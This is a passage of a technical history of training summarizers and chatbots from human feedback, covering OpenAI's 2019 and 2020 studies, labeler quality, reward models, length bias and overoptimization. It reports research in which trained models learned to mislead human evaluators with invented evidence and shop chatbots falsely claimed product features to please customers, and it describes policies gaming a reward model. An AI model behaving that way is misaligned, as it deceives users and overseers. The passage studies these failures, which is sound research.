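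Ziegler and colleagues also doubted that averaging more labels would solve their problem, because the question was ambiguous. If one summary contains an error, another repeats itself and a third misses the main point, two people can reasonably disagree about which is worst. They suggested asking labelers to describe a problem with a summary or to write a correction. Two people who disagree about the worst problem may still agree that the other has found a real one. Labelers would also find it harder to write an answer if they checked only for copied words.

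### Why the labelers' votes could not expose the problem

As in the style tasks, labelers from the pool that had supplied the training labels also judged the finished models. If they chose copies during training, the reward model learned to reward copying, the policy learned to copy, and the labelers chose copies again in the final test. The 96% win rate would be just as high if the labelers' standard were wrong.

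Scale AI's quality checks had a similar weakness. They compared freelancers' answers with those of trusted labelers, so a freelancer who looked only for copying would have passed if the trusted labelers also favored copies.

Other comparisons revealed the problem. The labelers' votes against the human-written references were implausibly lopsided, and lead-3's results showed that a summarizer could win without selecting anything. ROUGE, despite its faults, ranked the main models below the supervised baseline. Finally, the researchers read the summaries themselves. They had routinely labeled results during the project, trusting themselves to do it honestly, but they were uneasy about publishing judgments of their own models and included only the accuracy counts.

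### A test with human evaluators, and its flaws

The 2019 labelers could have found the errors in a paraphrase by reading more carefully. On harder tasks, an evaluator may miss an error even when looking for it, and training on human judgments could then favor errors that are hard to see. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) set out to measure this in models with 7 billion parameters.

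One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for the choice. The other was to write short programs. Both tasks have known right answers, so the researchers could measure correctness and human approval separately. For the questions, they used PPO with two reward models, one trained on general preferences between chatbot replies and one on human judgments of similar arguments. For programming, the reward was for passing each problem's two easiest tests, which imitated the simple tests people wrote in a pilot study.

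They then hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. Evaluators earned $3 for each correct judgment of an answer and $1.50 for each wrong one. This gave them a reason to be careful, which the 2019 labelers may not have had. Correctness barely changed after training, but approval rose in all three settings. The false positive rate below is how often evaluators accepted a wrong output, measured on questions that both the original and the trained model got wrong.

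| Setting | Rise in approval (percentage points) | False positive rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models' arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote.

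The paper presents this as the outcome of a standard training setup. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) disputes that after an examination of the code. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the program cut them to fewer than 500 before they reached the policy. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, it rated 86% to 88% of the questions as no longer answerable. The reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, not the story. Because the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize it, training could teach the policy little except how to sound right.

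Chandna and colleagues fixed the setting with the general reward model. They gave both networks the full story, switched to a newer Llama model that could fit it, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had stayed close to 50%, which is what guessing would achieve.

The repair doesn't show which change mattered. When the researchers put the shortened stories back but kept the other changes, the policy learned little, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. In their summary, they attribute that pattern entirely to the missing information, which is a stronger claim than this result supports. They also tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. In the programming task, the length limit cut off about a third of the problems,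 a milder flaw whose effect nobody has measured.

Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply included in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*. They argue that many groups without a large laboratory's computing resources shorten their texts, and that hurried evaluators can't check a long document either. That fairly describes many labeling jobs, possibly including the one in 2019. But a hurried evaluator can still look up a passage, whereas these reward models had no access to the story. The original paper also didn't mention these restrictions.

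The human results still show that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, but not how often this would happen when the policy and the reward model have the information they need. Chandna and colleagues accept the general danger, and say that training on feedback from users has already led deployed systems to mislead people. They distinguish this from training on the judgments of paid annotators, which both OpenAI studies used.

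### Shopping advice rated too early

Evaluators can also lack information because a text's consequences come later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots that advise customers in a simulated shop. The chatbot sees a table of product features, while the customer has to ask about them. For example, a customer might need a television with 8K resolution when none of the three on offer has it.

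A larger language model played the customer and produced 10,000 training comparisons by choosing the better of two conversations. In one version, the simulated customer judged at the end of the conversation. In the other, called hindsight simulation, it first learned whether the purchase met its needs. A purchase that didn't meet the requirement scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying a $500 television when a suitable one cost $400 would score 0.8.

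When the chatbot was trained on immediate judgments, satisfaction rose while the value of the purchases fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim features that the products didn't have. Training on judgments made with hindsight improved both measures.

Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people across 10 shopping scenarios.

| | Immediate judgments | Hindsight |
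|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Right after the conversation, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one had given much worse advice. Those ratings alone would not have revealed the difference, just as the labelers' votes didn't in 2019. But these evaluators couldn't have caught it by working more carefully, because they couldn't see the product table. The test also didn't include an untrained chatbot, so it doesn't show that training raised approval among real people. The evidence for that rise comes from the simulated customers.

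A second paper from the group, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), measures the false claims directly in 3,600 shop scenarios. Before training on immediate judgments, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model claimed that a product had the desired feature in 11.8% of the cases where the information it was given showed otherwise. After training, the rate was 67.9%. When the information was missing, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The researchers also used the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers to estimate what it treated as true. These estimates changed much less than its claims, which suggests that it had not simply become confused about the products.

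The second paper reuses models from the first, so the two papers are not independent. The models also trained on the choices of a simulated customer, without human labels. The papers' strength is that the researchers knew every product's features and could count each false claim, whereas Ziegler and colleagues could count them only by reading summaries 30 at a time.

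## Summarizing Reddit posts with batched labels in 2020

In 2019, the labelers had rewarded copying and the quality checks had missed it. For the 2020 study, the group kept the training loop but changed how it hired, taught and monitored labelers. It also used larger models, started every policy from a supervised baseline and gave PPO an extra network. Because the group made all these changes at once, the results show that the new setup worked better, but often not which change was responsible.

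Stiennon and colleagues aimed to produce the best possible summaries of fewer than 48 tokens, judged by their own standard. They defined a good summary as one that faithfully conveys the post to someone who reads only the summary. The labelers' job was to apply this standard to more comparisons than the researchers had time to make.

### Choosing the posts

The new policies trained only on Reddit posts, because simple copying works so well on news. When labelers rated news summaries from 1 to 7, lead-3, which copies an article's first three sentences, averaged 6.23, and the reference summaries averaged 5.54. The researchers checked a sample of the judgments for labeling errors. In 20 of 143 cases, the labeler had rated lead-3 at least three points higher than the reference. Of those 20 references, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. This is probably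 because the references are "highlights" from news sites, often meant for readers who had already seen the headline, which the dataset leaves out.

Some of the 2019 votes against the news references may therefore have been reasonable. That doesn't explain the votes on Reddit posts, where labelers preferred lead-3 to the references 97% of the time. In the 2020 evaluations, simple copying baselines did poorly on Reddit posts, which is good evidence that the new labelers weren't just looking for copied sentences.

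The group started with about 3 million posts. It removed duplicates, kept only forums that a general reader could understand, and dropped posts longer than 512 tokens, which left 287,790. Reinforcement learning needs no reference summaries, so it could use all of these except the roughly 5% held out for validation. For supervised training, the group also required a reference summary of 24 to 48 tokens, which left 123,169 posts. Very short references were usually poor, and the narrow range let the group compare models and references at similar lengths. About two thirds of the posts in this smaller set were about relationships.

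### Hiring and training the labelers

OpenAI now collected labels in large batches between training runs, which left time to work with the labelers. It hired about 80 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. It paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, which weakened the incentive to rush, although new labelers still had to meet a minimum speed.

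The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, discussed disagreements with a few labelers, and then wrote instructions for the rest. The instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance: a summary should capture the essence of the post, be clear, be accurate, serve the same purpose as the original, be concise, and match the post's style. New labelers went through paid training, in which they sometimes learned right away which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who agreed with the researchers often enough could stay.

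Before reading a post, labelers wrote down what they took each summary to mean. One reference summary in the dataset begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified." Someone who reads only this might think a couple had waited three years to go on a date. But the writer had a date with someone he had just met, and had never been on a formal date in his earlier three-year relationship. A labeler who read the post first could easily miss this ambiguity.

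Labelers then read the post and compared two summaries on a 9-point scale, from confident that the first was better to confident that the second was. About 10% to 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement and show labelers where they differed. The researchers also answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements by video call. They kept good labelers for the whole project and dismissed the worst performers.

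Labelers' standards could still drift over the months. To detect this, OpenAI included comparisons between the supervised baseline and the reference summaries in most batches. The share of votes for each stayed about the same, apart from random variation.

### How often people agreed

On pairs of summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised baseline, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). These margins are too large to show that the first rate is really higher.

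These rates aren't directly comparable with those from 2019, when people chose among four texts instead of two. One way to adjust for this is to rescale each rate so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1. The 77% rate then becomes (0.77 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.54.

| Pair | Reddit summaries, 2019 | Reddit summaries, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler and researcher | 38% (0.17) | 77% (0.54) |
| Two researchers | 61% (0.48) | 73% (0.46) |
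| Two labelers | 46% (0.28) | 69% (0.37) |

By this measure, researchers agreed with each other about as much as in 2019, while labelers agreed with researchers far more. The adjustment is rough, partly because the 2020 rates leave out comparisons where someone had no preference. But labelers also agreed with researchers more often than with each other in 2020, the reverse of 2019, which suggests that they now applied the researchers' standard. Over all the training comparisons, the two rates were nearly equal, at 72% between labelers and an estimated 73% between labelers and researchers.

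Much of the remaining disagreement came from hard choices. For example, one post is by a woman who is nervous about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother, who left when she was 14. The first summary says that she is unsure whether to try on dresses, which she doesn't quite say in the post. The second says only that she expects to cry and offend her future mother-in-law, which is accurate but misses most of the post. Four labelers chose the first summary and three chose the second.

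Taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77% on the comparisons that enough people had judged. The group still usually collected one judgment per comparison, to get as many comparisons as possible. Filtering the data generally made the reward model less accurate. Unsure judgments were less useful than confident ones but still worth including, and leaving out the labelers who agreed least with others didn't help.

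### The two-way loss

The reward model again gives each summary a score r, but it now learns from pairs. If the labeler prefers summary yᵢ to the other summary, y₁₋ᵢ, the loss is

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_i) - r(x,y_{1-i})\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If one summary scores 0.5 higher than the other, the predicted chance that a labeler prefers it is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)), or 62%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. When the difference is 0.5, the loss is 0.47 if the labeler prefers the higher-scoring summary and 0.97 if not.

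The formula uses only which summary the labeler preferred, not the labeler's rating on the 9-point confidence scale. The group used the confidence ratings to choose between reward models. It tested the models only on judgments where the labeler was confident enough that the group expected that labeler to agree with researchers 80% of the time.

After training, Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the reference summaries averaged 0. In 2019, the group had also rescaled the scores to a variance of 1, but the 2020 paper describes only the shift. A shift leaves the differences between scores unchanged, so they still represent predicted preferences. The final policy with 6.7 billion parameters ended 14 nats from the supervised baseline with β at 0.05, so its average KL penalty was 0.7. A score difference of that size corresponds to a 67% chance that the higher-scoring summary is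 preferred.

### Starting from the supervised baseline

The models resembled GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The group fine-tuned the pretrained models for one pass on the filtered Reddit summaries. The resulting supervised baseline generated summaries for labelers to compare and was the starting point for both the policy and the reward model.

In 2019, only the combined model had started with supervised training, and labelers had preferred the model that copied. The 2020 labelers no longer favored copies, so the supervised start was a much better choice.

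To check that the baseline was strong enough for a fair comparison, the researchers trained a 6.7-billion-parameter model on news in the same way. Its ROUGE scores were slightly higher than those of the best systems from mid-2019. In the final comparisons, every model generated the most likely token at each step, because this gave better summaries than random sampling.

### Separate networks for policy and value

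PPO uses a value function to estimate the expected reward, updating the estimate token by token. In 2019, the value function shared a network with the policy, the model that wrote the text, so correcting the estimates also changed the policy. Early in training, these corrections could damage what the policy had learned in pretraining.

Stiennon and colleagues used a separate network for the value function and started it as a copy of the reward model. In a direct comparison, separate networks scored clearly higher than a shared one on the learned reward, but the test didn't measure human preference. Some of the advantage may have come from a better starting point if the separate value function also started from the reward model in this test, as it did in the main runs.

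Ziegler and colleagues had tried using a single network for the policy and the reward model, but that failed for a different reason, the shortage of human labels. A value function has plenty of training data, because each episode provides a new reward to predict. The danger of sharing a network between the value function and the policy is that updates to the value function can disturb the policy.

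Separate networks take more memory. A run in 2020 needed the policy, the value function, the reward model and an unchanged copy of the supervised baseline for the KL penalty. At 6.7 billion parameters each, the four networks total almost 27 billion.

### Four generations of reward model

The researchers collected labels in batches, choosing which models' summaries to compare by what seemed best at the time. They improved the training settings and cleaned the data as they went. They trained four generations of reward model, each on all the labels collected by then. The counts below come from adding up the paper's list of comparisons.

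| Generation | Total comparisons | New comparisons | New ones with a summary from a reinforcement-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,790 | 10,790 | 0 |
| 2 | 41,914 | 31,124 | 0 |
| 3 | 47,145 | 5,231 | 2,599 |
| 4 | 64,709 | 17,564 | 12,081 |

The total is 123 lower than the 64,832 comparisons the paper reports elsewhere. By this count, 14,680 comparisons, or 23%, include at least one summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. About 63% compare only reference summaries and summaries from supervised models. The rest include best-of-N summaries, which a reward model picked from several candidates.

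Labelers had therefore produced almost two thirds of the data before they saw any summary from a policy trained with reinforcement learning. The first such policy had a strong penalty (β = 0.35) and moved only 1.8 nats from its starting point. The last round concentrated on policies like the final ones. It included more than 4,600 comparisons with summaries from a policy 19 nats from the supervised baseline, and the final 1.3-billion-parameter policy ended at 18 nats. The last reward model was therefore trained on summaries from about the same distance, though two policies equally far from the baseline can still write quite different summaries.

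Stiennon and colleagues think a simpler, more systematic procedure would probably give the same results. They didn't compare batched labels with the same number of labels collected all at once, so the study doesn't show how much the later rounds contributed.

### Preferences on Reddit posts

The main test measured how often labelers preferred a model's summary to the reference summary. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summary 61% of the time and a 13-billion-parameter supervised model's summary 43% of the time. (OpenAI's post gives the larger model's size as 12 billion.) The test didn't compare the two models directly, but under the Bradley–Terry formula, these figures would imply that labelers prefer the smaller model's summary to the larger model's about 67% of the time.

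Labelers preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the references in about 70% of comparisons. The 2019 summarizer had achieved 96% on Reddit posts, but the lower figure is more believable because the 2019 labelers rejected human-written summaries almost automatically. In the 2020 evaluations, labelers agreed with researchers 73% of the time. This check is important because the evaluators still came from the group that had supplied the training labels.

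Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coverage of the important points, coherence and overall quality. The policies beat the supervised baselines on all four, especially coverage. The larger policy received a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised baseline of the same size and 23% for the references. The references were a weak standard, since Reddit users had written many of them quickly or carelessly. OpenAI's post says the models had probably not reached human-level performance and still made false statements.

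The researchers measured copying by looking for two-word sequences that appeared in the same order in the post and the summary. The overlap was 46% for the larger policy and 49% for its supervised baseline. For the 1.3-billion-parameter models, reinforcement learning raised it slightly, from 49% to 53%. Neither policy had degenerated into copying. Better labels are probably only part of the explanation, because the combined model of 2019 had copied just 6% of its sentences on Reddit posts despite learning from the old labelers.

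### The drift toward longer summaries

The policies' summaries became longer during training until they were close to the 48-token limit. Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, which can cover more of the post. A higher win rate could therefore reflect greater length more than better writing.

To separate the two, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the human comparisons. It can be written as

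$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(q_A - q_B + c \log\frac{\text{length of } A}{\text{length of } B}\right)$$

where q is a quality score for each model and c measures the effect of length. Setting the last term to zero gives the expected preference at equal lengths. For the larger policy, the win rate against the references fell from 70% to 65%. In log odds, that is a drop from 0.85 to 0.62, so length explains about a quarter of the policy's advantage over the references. It explains about a third of the gap between this policy and the supervised baseline of the same size.

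The adjustment assumes that extra length has the same effect for every model. A plot of quality against length supports the main result without this assumption, because the larger policy did better than its supervised baseline at every length. Neither analysis shows what a policy would have written if the group had trained it to be brief.

The reward model favored longer summaries more than people did. The researchers asked labelers to improve existing summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model and other labelers preferred the edited versions. When the edit shortened the summary, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the edited version 62.6% of the time, and people preferred it 76.4% of the time. The appendix gives slightly different figures for this test and also covers edits that added length.

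| Improving edit | Reward model prefers it | People prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the summary shorter | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| Makes the summary longer | 89.2% | 88.6% |

The reward model matched people on the longer edits, so its errors were mainly on the shorter ones. People also approved of longer edits more often, perhaps because many of them added something important that was missing.

The preference for length is hard to see in an ordinary pair of summaries. When the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised baseline wrote both, labelers chose the longer one 57% of the time and the reward model 60%. But a policy trains on a million episodes, and adding words is one of the easiest ways to gain a little reward in nearly all of them. In the published example about the beach date, the policy's summary uses some of its space for the useful detail that the couple will cycle there, and some for a closing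 "Thanks!"

### News articles without news training

The researchers also gave the Reddit-trained models news articles to summarize. Labelers rated each summary from 1 to 7 instead of comparing them directly, because the summaries differed too much in length for a fair comparison. T5 in the table is a Google language model fine-tuned on news summaries.

| Summaries | Average length (characters) | Average rating | Rating change per 100 extra characters |
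|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised on Reddit, 6.7 billion | 127 | 4.41 | +0.38 |
| Human feedback on Reddit, 6.7 billion | 175 | 5.25 | +0.87 |
| Supervised on news, 6.7 billion | 300 | 5.40 | +0.37 |
| References | 314 | 5.54 | +0.14 |
| T5 | 316 | 5.92 | +0.30 |
| Lead-3 | 475 | 6.23 | +0.34 |

Training on human feedback about Reddit posts clearly improved the policy's summaries of news articles. The policy nearly matched a model of the same size that had trained on news summaries, although its summaries were little more than half as long. However, the first three sentences of the article, used as a summary, received the best rating.

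OpenAI's post makes a stronger claim, that with length controlled the policy's summaries rated higher than the references, but this depends on the length used for the comparison. The table's last column implies that the policy would score about 6.5 if its summaries were as long as the references, at 314 characters. But that is more than four standard deviations above the policy's average length, so the figure is a guess about summaries it almost never wrote. At 175 characters, well within the references' range of lengths, the references would score about 5.3, roughly the same as the policy. The paper's own description, "nearly as good as the references", is the safer conclusion.

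*Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) reports a later test of the same kind, with OpenAI's GPT-4 judging the summaries instead of people. On news articles, a PPO policy that had not trained on news had a win rate of 8.5%, compared with 10.5% for a model with supervised training on news. The two were again close, but both win rates were very low, so this is weak evidence that such policies write excellent news summaries.

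### The cost and the missing baseline

Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy took the equivalent of one GPU running for about 320 days. Collecting the labels took thousands of hours of paid work and much of the researchers' own time. Even if the paid work totaled only 2,000 hours, each comparison would have taken almost two minutes on average.

OpenAI argues in its post that human feedback is more cost-effective than scaling up, because a small model trained with it can beat a much larger supervised one. This comparison counts the cost of computing but not the cost of the labelers. Both kinds of model learned from summaries that Reddit users had written for free, but the models trained with feedback also used thousands of hours of labelers' careful judgments.

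A fair comparison would require spending the same labeling budget on high-quality summaries written by trained labelers, then fine-tuning a supervised model on them. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this and say that it would have been too expensive. The supervised baseline was at a disadvantage because even a model that imitated the reference summaries perfectly would win only about half of its comparisons with them. Imitation was therefore unlikely to produce a win rate well above 50%, though better demonstrations could have raised the rate a supervised model could reach. The results show that human feedback improved on the available Reddit summaries, but not that comparing summaries is a better use of labelers' time than writing them.

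*Balancing the Budget* (2025) studies how to divide a fixed annotation budget between demonstrations and preferences for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. One of its tasks uses OpenAI's 2020 comparisons, but the demonstrations for that task are again the Reddit users' own summaries, so the paper doesn't supply the baseline that was missing in 2020.

### Reproducing the results with open models

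In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues reproduced the whole procedure with Pythia, a family of open language models. They used OpenAI's published comparisons and trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, each size four times with different random seeds. They used one learning rate throughout, whereas OpenAI had searched for good learning rates separately at each stage.

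Larger models again did better. The average accuracy of the reward models on held-out human comparisons rose from 62.8% at the smallest size to 66.9% at the middle size and 68.9% at the largest. GPT-3.5, which judged the summaries in place of people, preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy to the references almost 80% of the time. The two larger sizes also beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. Two of the four policies of the smallest size overoptimized the reward, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time.

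The 80% isn't comparable to OpenAI's 70% because the judges were different. GPT-3.5's preferences matched those of the two larger reward models 73% and 77% of the time, but matched the smallest model's only about 40% of the time. Its choices are therefore useful for checking the general pattern, but they don't replace the 2020 labelers' judgments.

The bias toward length appeared again. The policies wrote longer summaries than the supervised models, and their win rate rose with length, though they still beat the supervised models at any given length. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues point out that the pattern could be due either to GPT-3.5 favoring length regardless of quality or to longer summaries being better within the limit.

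They also suggest why OpenAI's policies wrote summaries of close to 48 tokens but never more. They suspect that the program always generated 48 tokens and cut the text at the first end-of-text token. If there was no such token, it probably gave the summary a fixed score of −1, as the 2019 code did for texts without a period in the right place. A policy could then gain from using most of the 48 tokens but would lose reward if it failed to finish within them. This requires the model to learn when to stop, which it can't do if the program also uses the end-of-text token as filler, because training then ignores the token and the summaries run on.

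The reproduction differs from the original in at least one respect. For reinforcement learning, it reused the 116,722 training posts that had suitable reference summaries, going through them more than eight times in a million episodes. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues describe this as an educated guess about OpenAI's procedure. According to the 2020 paper, however, OpenAI used the larger set of posts for this stage, which would mean fewer than four passes. The similar results suggest that this difference wasn't crucial.

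*Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) reports more recent PPO runs on the same task, used as a baseline for a new method. GPT-4 preferred the PPO policy to its supervised starting point 70.4% of the time with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and 68.4% with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. These runs were not a reproduction and used a different point of comparison, but they confirm that PPO improves on the supervised starting point with other models and another judge.

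## Optimizing the 2020 reward model until summaries got worse

The final policies of 2020 wrote better summaries because their reward model was accurate enough for the amount of optimization Stiennon and colleagues applied. They also weakened the KL penalty step by step to find out how far they could optimize a policy before the reward model's scores became useless.

### Higher scores, worse summaries

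The group trained policies with different values of β against rm3, the third of its four generations of reward model. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries, so the researchers could compare how often labelers preferred a policy's summaries with how often rm3 predicted they would.

Under light optimization, labelers preferred the policies' summaries more often. As the penalty weakened further, the share of summaries that rm3 predicted labelers would prefer kept rising, while the share they actually preferred fell. Eventually rm3's predictions were anti-correlated with human preference.

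The paper lists β and the final KL divergence for three policies trained against rm3. It also includes samples from a fourth with a much higher divergence, 250 nats, but doesn't give its β. The last column of the table shows the typical ratio between the policy's probability for a token and the supervised baseline's, calculated by spreading the divergence over a 48-token summary.

| β | KL divergence (nats) | Typical ratio per token |
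|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.07 | 9.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.05 | 19.0 | 1.5 |
| not given | 250 | about 180 |

Halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 made the divergence five times as large, so a modest change in the coefficient can move a policy much further from its starting point. All four policies also diverged further than any policy whose summaries were in rm3's training data. The most heavily optimized of those summaries came from a best-of-63 policy, only 3.2 nats from its supervised starting point.

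The group later had labelers compare summaries from the three milder policies and used those comparisons to train the final reward model, which produced the main results. It published no such curve for that model. The experiment is good evidence that optimization can go too far, but it doesn't show at what point optimizing against the final model would start to make summaries worse.

### The gymnastics post

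OpenAI's post on the study illustrates the decline with three summaries of a Reddit post by an athletic 28-year-old man who wants to take up gymnastics but wonders if he is too old. The first is clumsy but correct, with a question about whether it is too late to become a "gymnaste". The second is more fluent and detailed, but its question, "Is it too late for me given I live in San Jose CA?", wrongly implies that the city is the obstacle. The third, from the overoptimized policy, begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and later mentions damage to his academic progress, which is not in the Reddit post.

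The policy's other summaries follow almost the same template. Someone is stubborn, a reasonable compromise has failed, the situation is "negatively effecting" two areas of life, and the writer begs for help. In the summary of a post about a broken fridge, the landlord "stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair".

Stiennon and colleagues don't analyze what rm3 overvalued, but the template gives a fair indication. A good summary of a relationship post, the most common kind in the data, often names a conflict, its effects and the advice the writer wants. The reward model seems to have learned to score summaries highly for including these, while giving too little weight to spelling, grammar and whether the details were true.

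A separate test supports part of this. The researchers took reference summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't usually ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the altered summary higher than the original 66% of the time, while the 6.7-billion-parameter model did so only 25% of the time.

Even at a KL divergence of 250 nats, the summaries give a rough idea of each post. The 2019 policies trained without a KL penalty wrote the same cheerful nonsense whatever the prompt. The sentiment classifier didn't score relevance, whereas rm3 had learned from comparisons in which relevance mattered.

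OpenAI adds that the best samples had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the reference summaries. Further optimization therefore pushed toward scores that hardly any human-written summary had reached, and for which the reward model had few good examples.

### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling is a second way to optimize a reward, without training the policy. The supervised baseline generates N summaries of a post, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. Stiennon and colleagues used it to produce summaries for labelers and to compare measures of quality.

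The method's KL divergence from the baseline has a simple formula. Let u be the fraction of the baseline's summaries that score below a given summary. For a single random summary, u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N has the probability density N u^(N−1), so its log ratio to the baseline is log N + (N − 1) log u. The average of log u under this density is −1/N, which gives

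$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The KL divergence between best-of-N sampling and the baseline is 1.2 nats for N = 8, 3.2 for N = 64, 5.2 for N = 512 and 6.6 for N = 2,048, the largest number the group tried. Reaching 19 nats would take almost 500 million samples per post, so in practice best-of-N stays fairly close to the baseline.

The derivation assumes that no two samples tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the exact divergence can be smaller than the formula's value and can stop growing as N increases. If the baseline writes the best text 10% of the time, the divergence cannot exceed log 10, or 2.3 nats, however large N is. Summaries of up to 48 tokens rarely repeat exactly, so the formula should be close for them.

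When best-of-N and PPO reached the same average reward, labelers judged their summaries about equally good, but the PPO policy was farther from the baseline in KL divergence. KL divergence therefore doesn't measure how strongly a policy has optimized the reward, and five nats of best-of-N may represent much more optimization than five nats of PPO.

### Optimizing ROUGE instead

The team also used best-of-N to test ROUGE directly, the word-overlap measure that most earlier researchers had used as a reward. They drew N summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter baseline and picked the best by ROUGE or by one of three reward models. Labelers then compared the chosen summaries with the reference summaries. With ROUGE, the rate at which labelers preferred the chosen summaries peaked at a smaller N and a substantially lower level than with any of the reward models, and the summaries then got worse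 much faster.

ROUGE did worse than the reward models even though it is calculated from the reference summary, which let the program choose the sample closest to one a human had written. The reward models' scores were computed from only the post and the sample.

The group also took pairs of summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter model and measured how often each method picked the same one as a labeler.

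| Agreement with a labeler | Supervised baseline's summaries | Human feedback policy's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 71% | 60% |
| Reward model, 6.7 billion | 70% | 62% |
| Reward model, 1.3 billion | 68% | 57% |
| ROUGE | 57% | 50% |
| Amount of copying | 56% | 53% |
| Probability under the 6.7-billion baseline | 54% | 47% |

On the trained policy's summaries, ROUGE was no more accurate than chance. The larger reward model was also less accurate than before, but so were the labelers, probably because the summaries had become harder to tell apart. The labelers' 60% has a margin of error of about six points, so the reward model's slight lead means little. The final reward model, used here, had trained on comparisons from policies as far away as 19 nats. The same test on summaries from the 250-nat policy might have given very different results.

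### What the reward model got right

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven sizes of reward model, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8. The three doublings from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons therefore added only about 3.3 points. With the full dataset, the 6.7-billion-parameter model approached the accuracy of a single person.

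It also did well on tests that require some understanding of the text. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. In another test, labelers improved summaries with minimal edits. The reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and other people preferred it 84.1% of the time.

Some results were weaker. The larger model scored a post's title above the same title printed twice only 58% of the time, compared with 85% for the smaller model, so a larger reward model was not more reliable in every respect. The larger model scored the reference summary above the first three sentences of the post in just 56% of cases. One human edit that improved a summary about a friend, a tarantula and a smashed phone lowered the score by 0.64. Under the two-way loss, that difference means a 65% predicted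 chance that a labeler would prefer the unedited version.

### How an accurate reward model can still fail

These tests used ordinary summaries or summaries that people had altered in specific ways. A policy in training produces whatever earns a high score, including texts that no tester thought to try. If the reward model overrates one summary in a thousand, its measured accuracy barely changes, but a policy can learn to write that kind of summary every time.

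A small example, adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), reproduces the whole curve. An initial model can write three texts, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times a spurious feature, such as a plea for help, which is 1 in the third text and 0 in the others. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst text has the highest reward.

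A test on pairs of different texts from the initial model would find that the reward ranks 92% of them correctly, because the third text so rarely appears. The formula for the best possible policy, which multiplies each initial probability by e^(r/β) and rescales, gives these results:

| β | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
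| 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

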